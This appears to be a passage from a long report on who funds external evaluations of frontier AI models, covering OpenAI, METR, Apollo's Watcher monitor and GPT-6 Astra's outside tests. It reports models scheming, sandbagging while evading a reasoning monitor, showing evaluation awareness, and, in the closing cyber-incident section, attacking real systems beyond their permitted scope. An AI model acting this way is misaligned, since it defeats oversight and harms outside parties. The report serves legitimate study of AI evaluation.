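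OpenAI can compensate assessors with direct payment, credits towards the cost of using its models, or both. It makes no payment contingent on an assessor's results. The policy would allow OpenAI to pay the full salary costs of an evaluator that tests for scheming, or to provide only free use of the model. Because the policy gives no amounts, it is good evidence that OpenAI is willing to contribute but much weaker evidence of how much.

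The prices are hard to discover because OpenAI's sample contract terms classify the terms of the agreement as confidential. An assessor working under them can't publish its fee without permission, and the same clauses would apply to a jailbreak tester. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI pays more for a week of attacks on its filters than for a week of tests for scheming.

OpenAI also says the policy is meant to keep outside assessors as a group well funded over the long term. This part of its motive resembles a donor's more than an ordinary customer's, because the assessors' work also benefits Anthropic, Google and governments. The payments might therefore be easier to cut in a bad year, since a company can stop supporting a public good without losing any product it sells.

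Whether the offer counts as paying demand depends on how strictly one reads "a specified test". OpenAI describes its independent evaluations as open-ended. It agrees on an area of risk with the outside team, which then applies its own methods. A company that orders an audit often gives the auditor similar freedom, and people still say it bought the audit. By that standard, OpenAI is a paying client for loss-of-control evaluation whenever the assessor accepts its money. Apollo is the most likely example because it accepts developers' money, though it now also has investors, and neither company has published a fee.

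### METR's refusal

METR is the clearest case of a tester that refuses payment from developers. OpenAI doesn't say which assessors decline its payments, but METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had adopted its policy of offering to pay assessors, so the lack of a paid contract between them is at least partly METR's choice. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes the auditing of frontier AI, also refuses developers' money.

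METR says independent funding lets it pursue the research it finds most promising and helps keep that research accurate. Readers might reasonably worry about money from a developer even if it didn't affect the findings, because METR often judges in its reports whether a company's safety argument is credible.

Nothing METR or OpenAI has published shows how much OpenAI would have paid if METR had accepted its money. If an evaluation cost METR $500,000 in staff time and OpenAI would have offered $50,000, donors would have covered 90% of the cost even if METR had accepted. If OpenAI would have offered the full amount, METR's policy moved the entire cost from OpenAI to METR's donors.

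### Free tokens, access and what they are worth

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts access to models and free tokens, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided. METR uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so some of this support works like a general subsidy that goes beyond the cost of testing any one company's product.

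The subsidy is hard to value. If a developer gives an evaluator tokens that have a list price of $2 million and cost $500,000 to produce, the developer has given up $500,000, or less if its computers would otherwise have been idle. The evaluator has saved $2 million if it would have bought the same number of tokens, but much less if it would have bought fewer. Any of these figures could go into a table of who funds what, and the largest is at least four times the smallest.

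Donations pay the researchers, but some of the most important loss-of-control work also needs access to unreleased models, which developers don't sell. No donor could have bought the access METR had for the Frontier Risk Report. A developer could stop such a project by withdrawing its cooperation, even if METR had the whole $71 million in the bank.

In-kind help therefore fits poorly into the usual division between client-paid and donor-funded work. When METR evaluates a model before release under an unpaid agreement, donors pay for the labour and the developer supplies the access and much of the computing. It is fair to call the evaluation donor-funded as long as readers understand that the developer also contributed.

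### The AI Safety Fund

Developers have also put money into loss-of-control research through a shared fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with several philanthropic partners, among them Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's total funding at over $10 million. The Meridian Institute ran the fund at first. The Forum, the developers' own industry body, took over when the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

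The announcement lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who together received more than $5 million. One was Apollo Research, which was funded to build "black box scheming monitors" for AI agents. These monitors try to detect covert misbehaviour from an agent's actions, without examining the model's internal workings. They are meant to catch scheming while an agent is in use, so the grant doesn't quite pay for a propensity evaluation. But the work is closely related, because an evaluator also has to judge from a record of an agent's actions whether it was scheming.

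Judging by the titles, only one of the 11 projects, Apollo's, was about scheming. Two others were about oversight and sanctions among groups of interacting AI agents, which also bears on control. Most of the rest, including work by Faculty, SecureBio and FAR.AI, dealt with biology, cyberattacks or other deliberate harm. The Forum didn't publish the individual amounts, but an equal split would have given each recipient about $450,000.

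A grant of this kind is weaker evidence of demand than a contract. The four companies and philanthropists contributed to a common pool, and a review process picked the projects, so the companies didn't each decide that they wanted Apollo's monitor enough to pay for it. The fund does show that developers' money can reach a loss-of-control researcher without a direct sale. METR's recent fundraising, at $71 million, is about seven times the fund's total.

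### What Anthropic and Google pay for

There is less evidence of payments by Anthropic and Google than by OpenAI, and a larger share of it concerns misuse. Anthropic contracted Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, and Irregular's founders have said they earn revenue from Anthropic. Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped pay for the prizes in Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest.

Both companies contributed to the AI Safety Fund, and both have given METR access and tokens. Apollo has also tested several Claude models, though that alone doesn't show that Anthropic paid for the tests. Anthropic's plan to host outside evaluators doesn't settle who will pay them either, because a company can provide workspace and system access while a foundation pays the evaluators' wages.

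Google also pays for loss-of-control evaluation through the work of its own staff, which no contract would record. Its researchers built the tests that hid opportunities to scheme inside real research code. Developers do most of their testing themselves, so a company might spend heavily on loss-of-control evaluation and still buy almost none of it from outsiders. That spending would not help an independent tester stay in business, but it is some evidence that developers value the results.

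### Which meanings of "unfunded" hold in late 2026

Funding for loss-of-control evaluation grew sharply in 2026, and the field also has paying clients. The European Commission buys advice and tests on the subject, the UK has paid for work on autonomous capabilities, and OpenAI offers to pay everyone who assesses its models. METR's dealings with developers are an exception to this pattern of paid work.

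Most of the publicly known money for loss-of-control evaluation comes from sources other than AI developers. This is partly because METR announces its fundraising and governments publish their contracts, while OpenAI's agreements keep their terms confidential. If OpenAI paid Apollo several million dollars a year, the public record might not show it. The known sums are therefore a minimum for each source, and they probably understate developers' share the most.

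The third premise is also partly wrong to attribute reliance on donors to clients' unwillingness to pay. METR, which receives the most donations of the testers discussed here, refuses payment from developers for its work, so it would need donors even if every developer offered to cover its costs. The premise fits research acceleration better, since no developer is publicly known to have offered to pay the full cost of a study like METR's assessment of Anthropic.

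## Whether paying clients change what testers work on

The claim about money assumes that commercial testers work on what clients buy. METR refuses payment from AI companies, but other testers accept it, and some also have investors who expect the business to grow. Clients could shape the field's research by changing what these testers study, even if every published result were honest.

### Steering, selection and crowding out

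A tester's work could come to match what clients buy in several ways. One is steering, in which client demand changes what the tester works on. For example, a firm that would otherwise have studied scheming might test for jailbreaks instead because a developer offers it a large contract to do so.

Under selection, founders choose a field they already know and clients happen to want it, so nobody changes plans. Selection can also happen through survival. If ten start-ups follow their founders' interests and only the three with paying customers last, those three will seem to have followed the market, although none of them changed course.

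Crowding out happens when paid work takes staff from unpaid work that the firm still values. It should be measured by the amount of unpaid work that remains, not by its share of the total. If a testing firm with 20 researchers hires 15 product engineers, research drops from 100% of the staff to 57%, but the firm still has 20 researchers. If five of them then move to the product, the firm has lost a quarter of its research staff.

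Steering, selection and crowding out should each leave different evidence. The best evidence of steering would be a list of projects that staff proposed and managers rejected because nobody would pay for them. The best evidence of selection would be the founders' work before they had clients, and the best evidence of crowding out would be records of how staff spent their time. Testers rarely publish any of this except the founders' earlier work. Job advertisements, papers and products are weaker evidence, because a firm can advertise a product job without moving a researcher into it, and papers appear months after the work.

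### Apollo Research before the conversion

Apollo is the most useful case because it described its intentions before it had much money. When it launched in 2023, it had not decided whether to be a nonprofit or a limited kind of for-profit company. It considered selling audits, red teaming or interpretability tools, which help people study a model's internal workings. But it was wary of the incentives this would create, and would have preferred to take all its money from donors or the public sector. Its choice would depend on how much donors gave and whether it could find a product that both sold and improved safety. At the time it was $1.4 million short of its first-year budget.

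Apollo Research had clients early on. By May 2024, according to Apollo, the UK AI Security Institute had contracted it to develop deception evaluations, and it had tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release. OpenAI renewed its partnership with Apollo in September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*.

Two months later, Apollo Research said in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the parties it works for to pay fair market value. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Apollo has not published its fees, but it was plainly treating scheming evaluation as a paid service while still a nonprofit.

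Apollo's research also changed before the conversion. Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) describes technical work on evaluations and interpretability, along with a small governance team. The latest interpretability paper on Apollo's science page dates from February 2025, eleven months before the conversion. The new legal form therefore can't explain the change, though money, scientific results or departing staff could.

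### Investors and mission seats

On 20 January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had housed it, and becoming a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) cited "quickly growing market demand" for its safety research and evaluations, and thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet that demand at scale. Apollo was therefore describing demand for loss-of-control work, not a move into misuse testing. It also intended to "build out and shape this market", so it expected to influence its customers as well as respond to them.

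Apollo raised a seed round (an early investment in a start-up) to pay for product development. The venture firm 50Y led the round, and nine other investors took part, including Juniper Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not disclose the amount. Donors would continue to partly fund its governance work and some of its research.

Apollo took two steps to protect its research from commercial pressure. It put the product in a separate team, and it reserved the third and sixth board seats for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Mission directors held one of the board's three seats at the time and would hold two on a board of six. Apollo's announcement does not mention a veto, and without one the other directors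 could outvote them.

### Apollo's work before and after

The public record allows a rough comparison:

| | Before the conversion | After the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Evaluations, interpretability and governance (December 2024) | Scheming research, monitoring and governance (May 2026) |
| Evaluations listed from system cards | 10 since August 2024, including 7 in 2025 | 8 by early December 2026 |
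| Developers on that list | OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind |
| Product | None launched | Watcher, a monitor for AI agents |
| Staff sought | Engineers and researchers (2023) | Scheming and monitoring researchers, product engineers, policy and security staff |

Apollo's evaluations for developers did not decline. The list shows eight for 2026, compared with seven for all of 2025. The eight include Claude Opus 4.6, for which Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, and excluding it would make the two counts equal. The list is probably incomplete, because it includes only two developers for 2025, while Apollo says it ran evaluations for all major labs that year.

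In May 2026, Apollo Research's main questions were whether future models will have misaligned preferences by default and whether training against those preferences will fail. It made evaluations its second priority, which moved its research away from the service that developers most obviously buy.

The papers that followed fit this agenda. In July, Apollo published a study, done with OpenAI, of reward-seeking, which is a model's tendency to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. The study found that reinforcement learning for production models increases this tendency, an unflattering result for the companies that train them. In October, Apollo published work on GLM-5.3, a model from a developer that doesn't appear on its list of system-card evaluations, so the work was probably not done for a client.

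### Watcher and its customers

The clearest sign that clients steer testers' work is Watcher, a product that Apollo sells to companies using coding agents. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced it on 17 February, four weeks after the conversion. Apollo must have begun work on it before converting, so the product was probably a reason for the conversion rather than a result of it.

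One part of Watcher blocks an agent's dangerous actions as they happen, or redirects the agent. The other lets staff examine current and past sessions. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that Watcher catches 93% of high-severity failures, raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions, and adds 3% to 5% to the cost of running an agent. By late 2026, Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk of misaligned AI*.

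These numbers suggest how customers could influence the research. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an agent that takes 10,000 harmless actions interrupts its users 100 times. Users will complain about the interruptions, but might never discover that the monitor missed a case of scheming. They also care about cost, and Apollo offers a slightly less accurate "Lite" version that adds only 1% to 3% to it. Apollo wants its monitors to catch attempts to subvert oversight as well as leaked secrets and deleted files, but most customers will judge the monitors by whether they catch the leaks and deletions.

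Apollo's grant from the AI Safety Fund was also for monitoring, so Apollo might have done this work without commercial customers. But it would have had less reason to build a cheaper version or security profiles for whole companies.

Evidence of crowding out is harder to find. By May the monitoring team had a research group and a product group that fed into each other, so the two were less separate than the January announcement had suggested. Apollo later advertised for an engineering manager, a full-stack engineer, a product security engineer and a "forward deployed" engineer, who works directly with customers. It was also recruiting researchers in London and San Francisco to study scheming. Lack of staff was the main limit on its monitoring research, so product engineers may have competed with researchers for money and managers' time.

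A company's attention can shift even when its staff stay on the same teams. Apollo's team page lists its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, under both leadership and monitoring and product, while Alexander Meinke heads research. But Hobbhahn also testified to the US Senate about scheming in September, so he had not stopped working on the subject. Without headcounts for each team before and after January, nobody outside Apollo can tell whether the product displaced any research.

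### Gray Swan and Irregular

Gray Swan looks more like a case of selection. Several of its founders, including Matt Fredrikson, had helped write a 2023 paper on generating jailbreaks automatically, and they started the company to sell the kind of work they already did. Their focus on jailbreaks therefore isn't evidence that customers diverted them from studying loss of control.

Selection at the start doesn't rule out clients steering the work later. The company's customers now include businesses whose problems differ from those in academic jailbreak papers. Its reward hacking benchmark is a small move in the opposite direction, towards studying what models do without an attacker.

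Irregular's early history is less informative. Its first known government contract came so soon after its founding that it is hard to tell whether the founders picked the field because it had customers, because it interested them, or both. Irregular later moved from single hacking challenges to whole operations after the models improved, and any competent cyber evaluator would probably have done the same without being paid to.

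### Who sells tests of autonomy or AI research

If clients paid for loss-of-control evaluation, some company should be selling it. Apollo Research comes closest to doing so. Its system card work includes tests of "AI R&D sabotage", which measure whether a model can damage AI development work when it tries to. Apollo reports that GPT-5.3-Codex scored nearly perfectly on these tests and beat the human baselines, and that Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon nearly saturated the test suite eight months later. Apollo said it had become less confident about the upper limit of Argon's abilities. These tests examine loss of control in an AI research setting, but they don't measure how much AI speeds up research.

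Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, has researchers working inside OpenAI to monitor and debug a training run, mainly for OpenAI's own staff. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work is easier to sell than a measurement of risk because it helps a developer fix the model it is training.

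There is no clear public example of a company selling developers a time-horizon measurement or a study of research acceleration. Weak demand could explain this, but start-ups could also be staying out because developers can already get this work from METR for free. The lack of sellers is therefore weaker evidence of low demand than it would be if METR charged.

### Influence through access and citation

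A developer can influence a tester without paying it. The developer controls access to unreleased models, training records and staff, so a tester that needs these has a reason to propose projects the developer will accept. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to work on and seven principles for them to follow. One provision gives the developer time to fix problems before the assessor publishes them.

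OpenAI's first embedded assessments followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations, shorter than Apollo's four months.

Apollo had some influence over its assignment, since OpenAI appears to have accepted the questions Apollo proposed six weeks earlier. But OpenAI restricted where Apollo could look for answers. Meinke said OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

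Apollo is also limited in what it can learn from OpenAI's staff. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says none of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

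Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This gives a tester a reason to prefer questions it can answer from data, since answers from interviews may never be published.

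METR's part in the programme shows that a developer can influence what testers work on without paying them. METR is to assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will choose its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. A tester that can rely on donations instead of a developer's fees still needs the developer's permission.

Developers also decide which outside results their customers and regulators see in a system card. In text it supplied for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant". A citation has commercial value, and Gray Swan advertised its own when it announced its funding. A young firm might therefore choose a test that developers like to cite over one they would probably omit, even if neither paid a fee.

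### Leicht's argument about frightening results

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a recent model, AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that these incentives favour the wrong tests. He says journalists and social media reward testers for showing that a model can do something alarming. Testers get less reward for measuring propensities precisely, because a headline about a model that deceives people 1% of the time is almost as good as one about a model that does so 50% of the time.

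Leicht thinks developers benefit too. A finding that a model can plan and scheme supports a company's claim to be close to human-level AI, and a warning about the model's hacking ability advertises its skill with software. Developers can promote such findings by giving the right testers access and featuring their results in system cards. Careful studies of propensity and narrower studies of how a particular harm might happen are likely to lose out.

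The best reply is in the system cards developers have since published, which include many Apollo findings that make poor publicity. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. It found unremarkably low rates of deception and sabotage in GPT-5.4, and its tests of GPT-6 Astra were inconclusive. A company that wanted only impressive and frightening results would have had little reason to include the GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra findings. Much of this work also now concerns propensity, which Leicht feared would lose out.

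This reply weakens his prediction about system cards more than his point about access. Readers can see the results that developers published, but not which tests they declined to host or report. Deception can also make a model look good because it seems clever. A developer could settle much of the dispute by listing every outside test it agreed to and explaining why it left out any results.

Leicht would prefer testing companies with less of a mission, working to orders from governments or civil society groups that have no stake in the testing business. He doesn't object to profit itself. Apollo's mission seats are meant to keep the tester committed to a cause while developers remain among its clients, which is nearly the opposite approach. Leicht's approach would reduce developers' influence over the choice of tests, but a government client could also influence that choice.

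### What a comparison with METR adds

Comparing Apollo before and after January 2026 can't show what the conversion caused, because too much else changed that year. Companies began running large numbers of coding agents, models became better at recognising tests, and OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. Any of these could have led a tester to shift towards monitoring and working inside developers.

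METR is a rough comparison for Apollo because it faced the same events without taking developers' money. Like Apollo, it expanded its work on monitoring and agreed to assessments inside OpenAI, so paying clients are probably not the main reason Apollo made those changes. But METR did not build a monitoring product for ordinary companies, and Apollo's decision to build one is the change most plausibly due to commercial demand.

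The comparison between METR and Apollo has weaknesses. METR had generous donors, whose preferences may have steered it towards monitoring, and both organisations needed access from the same developers. Apollo gave growing demand as its explanation in the same announcement as its investment round, when it had good reason to describe the market as large.

The evidence supports a modest version of the premise, since it consists of one conversion and two companies whose founders may simply have liked their field. Customers probably led Apollo to add a product, but there is little sign so far that they made it stop studying scheming. The effect could take longer to appear, because a seed round may support a start-up for a couple of years. Apollo will face a harder choice if Watcher needs more engineers while donations for research are falling. Annual figures from Apollo and several other testers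 for staff time on each kind of work would show whether research continues when that happens.

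## What the funding pattern means for which risks get tested

The claim's fourth premise is that dependence on donors and governments leaves some risks under-tested. Funding records alone can't confirm this, because the amount spent on a risk doesn't show how well anyone has examined it.

### Why spending is a poor guide to coverage

*Frontier AI Auditing* compares today's outside assessments with an ideal on nine dimensions, including access, scope, independence and the number of participating developers. Money helps with some of these more than others, since a larger grant can pay for more researchers but can't make a developer cooperate.

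Buck, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, distinguishes between producing new facts about a model and analysing facts the developer supplies. Apollo's scheming tests produce new facts, while METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports mostly analyse the company's own evidence. Buck suspects outsiders should produce only a small part of the evidence about a company's risks. If he is right, a few analysts with good access could achieve more than a large budget for new tests, as long as the developer's facts are complete and accurate.

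Some useful work is cheap. For example, Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, gave $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of evaluation results. The coalition had already built a data standard that makes results comparable across models and developers, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adopted that standard.

A simple test can also be more informative than an elaborate one. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on competition maths problems without letting it write out any reasoning. Astra solved half of the problems that take people about 31 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. The result matters for loss of control because a model that needs less written reasoning leaves less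 for a monitor to check. Apollo's scheming evaluation of the same model used more than 30,000 runs in simulated environments but was inconclusive.

Spending more on a safety test doesn't always answer its main question. Anthropic used interpretability tools to examine Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states during an automated audit of its behaviour. In 43% of transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how, or even in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Auditing ten times as many transcripts would make the 43% figure more precise, but it wouldn't show what the model does when it believes a situation is real.

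Records of outside funding also leave out developers' own tests. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and simulated how Astra would have continued them. OpenAI's monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider couldn't run this test without OpenAI's private data. Part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour.

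A risk that outsiders haven't tested may therefore still have had a lot of attention, although the public has to trust the developer's choice of tests and results. OpenAI did publish some unwelcome findings about Astra. When it told the model to underperform on a test without getting caught, a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of cases on one set of questions. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

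### What 75 system cards disclose

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations, about seven per system card. Outside organisations did about two of those seven. The same few outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders and evaluators were matched by chance.

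Chance is a weak baseline, because funders specialise and would tend to pick the same few testers even in a healthy field. The finding also covers companies and governments, so it isn't a criticism of donors in particular. The number of evaluations does not measure how well each risk is covered. A developer that commissions ten jailbreak tests and no autonomy test adds more to the total than one that commissions one of each.

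The study could only map what evaluators and funders disclose, which is often very little. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how thoroughly they described nine aspects of the evaluation, from 0 for nothing to 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the evaluators tested but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had. They averaged 0.15 for "integrity", which includes how the developer or funder chose the evaluators and who paid them. Only three of the 20 reports gave even minimal information on it.

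If testers receive hidden payments, public records may misstate how concentrated their funding is and whom they depend on. Suppose public records link ten testers to the same two foundations. If five of the testers also have confidential contracts with five different developers, their funding is less concentrated than it looks. If all five contracts are with OpenAI, the field depends less on donors than it seems, but much more on a single company that it evaluates.

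### The outside tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra shows these gaps in one model's testing. The main text does not state who paid for any of the outside tests, so the payers in this table are inferred from other public evidence. Irregular's founders have said they earn revenue from OpenAI, Apollo generally charges for its work, and OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors.

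| Risk | Tester | Likely payer | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Gray Swan | OpenAI | Version with safeguards on |
| Jailbreaks | Four unnamed private organisations | OpenAI | Testing API that showed which safeguards had blocked a request |
| Weak biological safeguards | SecureBio | Unknown | Two versions with safeguards |
| Help with biological weapons | SecureBio | Unknown | Pre-release version and one that doesn't refuse, both without filters |
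| Help with cyberattacks | Irregular | OpenAI | Not specified; tests ran in isolated environments |
| Attacks outside the assigned scope, and sabotage of safety research | UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Simulated environments, with some raw reasoning visible |
| Scheming | Apollo Research | OpenAI, at least in part | Near-final version for three days, with reasoning visible for two |
| Evasion of monitoring | UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Limited time; tests of Astra as an agent not completed |
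| AI research acceleration | None | OpenAI, for its own tests | Internal |

Five of the eight outside tests concern misuse and three concern loss of control, but the misuse results are easier to use. Gray Swan estimated that attackers would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of its scenarios, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2%. It accepted 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose meaningful risks to real systems. The loss-of-control testers also found worrying behaviour, but they warned that Astra might have acted differently because it suspected a simulation.

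The clearest gap in outside testing is research acceleration. OpenAI ran five tests itself. In one, models had to solve 41 real problems from its research experiments that had taken its researchers hours or days. Astra scored 78% on that test, below the level OpenAI associates with high risk, but the card includes no outside check of that judgement.

Lack of money probably doesn't explain this gap. METR does such evaluations without charging developers, and its donors had committed a large sum in August. On 23 September, less than three weeks after OpenAI published the Astra card, METR recorded its observations on the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it had tested through an API. The Mythos card includes both METR's work and tests by the UK institute (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). An outsider therefore tested the same risk at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. An outside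 test doesn't necessarily settle the question, though. Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the company's autonomy thresholds.

Time was a more obvious limit than money for the tests of Astra that took place. Apollo had three days. The UK institute has public funding and its own staff, but it couldn't finish testing how Astra might evade monitoring while working as an agent. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* describes very short deadlines as a wider problem and argues that developers control the terms whether or not they pay.

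Misuse testers face the same limit. When the UK institute couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, OpenAI said its own external red-teaming campaigns had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for this. OpenAI probably paid for plenty of testing, but that did not provide an independent check of the version it released.

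### When a large funder leaves

Donor-funded testers can lose most of their income from one year to the next. The newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from tax filings that Redwood Research, which tests safety methods, had $10 million in revenue in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024. The filings don't explain the drop. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024 by drawing on its savings.

The newsletter estimates that 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research comes through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The estimate may be unreliable, because the newsletter gives $336 million as both the grantmaker's AI safety funding since 2017 and its giving to all causes since 2011. But the founder of Coordinal Research, whose request for $1 million Coefficient Giving declined, also described the field as "effectively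 one big funder, and your job is to convince them".

Reliance on a handful of grantmakers could affect which risks get tested even if no tester closes. If those grantmakers all consider a risk remote, a researcher who wants to test for it may have nowhere else to apply for funding. *Key Institutional Considerations* calls a broader version of this danger "ideological capture".

Relying on donors does not always make testing unstable. Redwood's savings carried it through a year with almost no income, and a single large grant can make annual revenue look more erratic than the work it pays for. METR has deliberately spread its funding across many donors. Commercial testers can be just as exposed, since only a few companies develop frontier models and losing one as a client could seriously hurt a tester. The loss of donor funding is most dangerous for testing of research acceleration. A commercial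 firm or a government could continue some of the work on cyberattacks or scheming, but METR's studies of acceleration have no obvious replacement.

### Funders with ties to developers

Some funders have close ties to the companies their grantees examine. According to the newsletter, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. The newsletter found no evidence that his job had influenced grants, but it also found no safeguard against such influence.

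SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, is a second example. The newsletter names Jaan Tallinn as SaferAI's primary funder. Tallinn led an early investment round in Anthropic, and an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on projects including its rating method. Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, but SaferAI has also lowered the company's score three times, which is evidence against simple favouritism.

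Ties like these could do more damage by keeping tests from happening than by making scores too generous. Readers can check a published rating against its stated method, but they won't notice when a funder declines to support a study that might embarrass a company. The lack of evidence of influence is therefore only mildly reassuring.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that evaluators have tried to address such conflicts by proposing minimum conditions for independent work. These cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator with a conflict should step aside. METR's rule against donations from AI company employees may become more costly, because Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth. The co-founders have not named recipients, but if some of the money goes to testers, it will be hard to say whether donors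 or a developer paid for the work.

Replacing donors with paying clients would not remove the conflict of interest, since an evaluator paid by a developer is tied to it more directly than one funded by a foundation whose founder works there. Testers would also still depend on developers for access, though Buck says Redwood could survive without official relationships with developers.

### Developers that outsiders don't reach

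*Frontier AI Auditing* describes participation in outside assessments as voluntary and limited to a few developers. Developers also differ in how openly they report their evaluations. Of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues scored, the least informative were Mistral's report and DeepSeek's report on R1, which each averaged 0.22 out of 2. The scores measure how well the companies described their evaluations, not how well they carried them out.

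Outsiders can still test open-weight models without the developer's permission, as METR and CAISI have done with DeepSeek's, because anyone can download such a model and run it for as long as they like. But these tests don't reveal how the developer trained the model, what its unreleased systems can do, or whether it monitors its own agents. If a developer releases no models, outsiders can test its systems only by invitation.

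Donor funding can cover developers that client funding doesn't. A developer that doesn't want an outside evaluation won't buy one, so tests that developers pay for will only cover willing companies. Donors and governments can pay for tests of the other companies' public models, though their reach is limited.

### What the cyber incidents revealed about loss of control

A test funded to study one risk can also provide evidence about another. In the clearest examples, from July 2026, models taking cyber tests for Irregular and the UK institute acted against real systems.

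OpenAI describes the UK institute's exercise as a set of three connected, simulated networks that agents had to break into. The institute turned off the filters that block cyberattacks and gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet.

The institute found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another developer's models. In one, Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, and it also registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The attempt failed, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server. The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data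 transfers on 28 July, three days after the exercise began, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

At Irregular, by contrast, the internet access was accidental. One model broke into the real website that shared a name with its fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the simulation. If so, this is weaker evidence of a model disregarding its limits than the events at the UK institute, where the agents had a list of permitted targets.

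The Next Web reports that the three incidents Anthropic found in its 141,006 cyber runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs. If every run had the same chance of an incident, a separate loss-of-control test with 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of producing one. Anthropic could find such rare events because it ran so many misuse tests. The rate may have been much higher among runs with internet access, since a properly isolated agent couldn't reach a real company.

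The incidents led Anthropic to raise its estimate of alignment risk, and they also influenced later tests. The UK institute built a new evaluation around recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source software projects. In simulated cyber exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs when it wasn't told whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when it was told more clearly that it couldn't. Developers can therefore greatly reduce such attacks with clear instructions, but not eliminate them.

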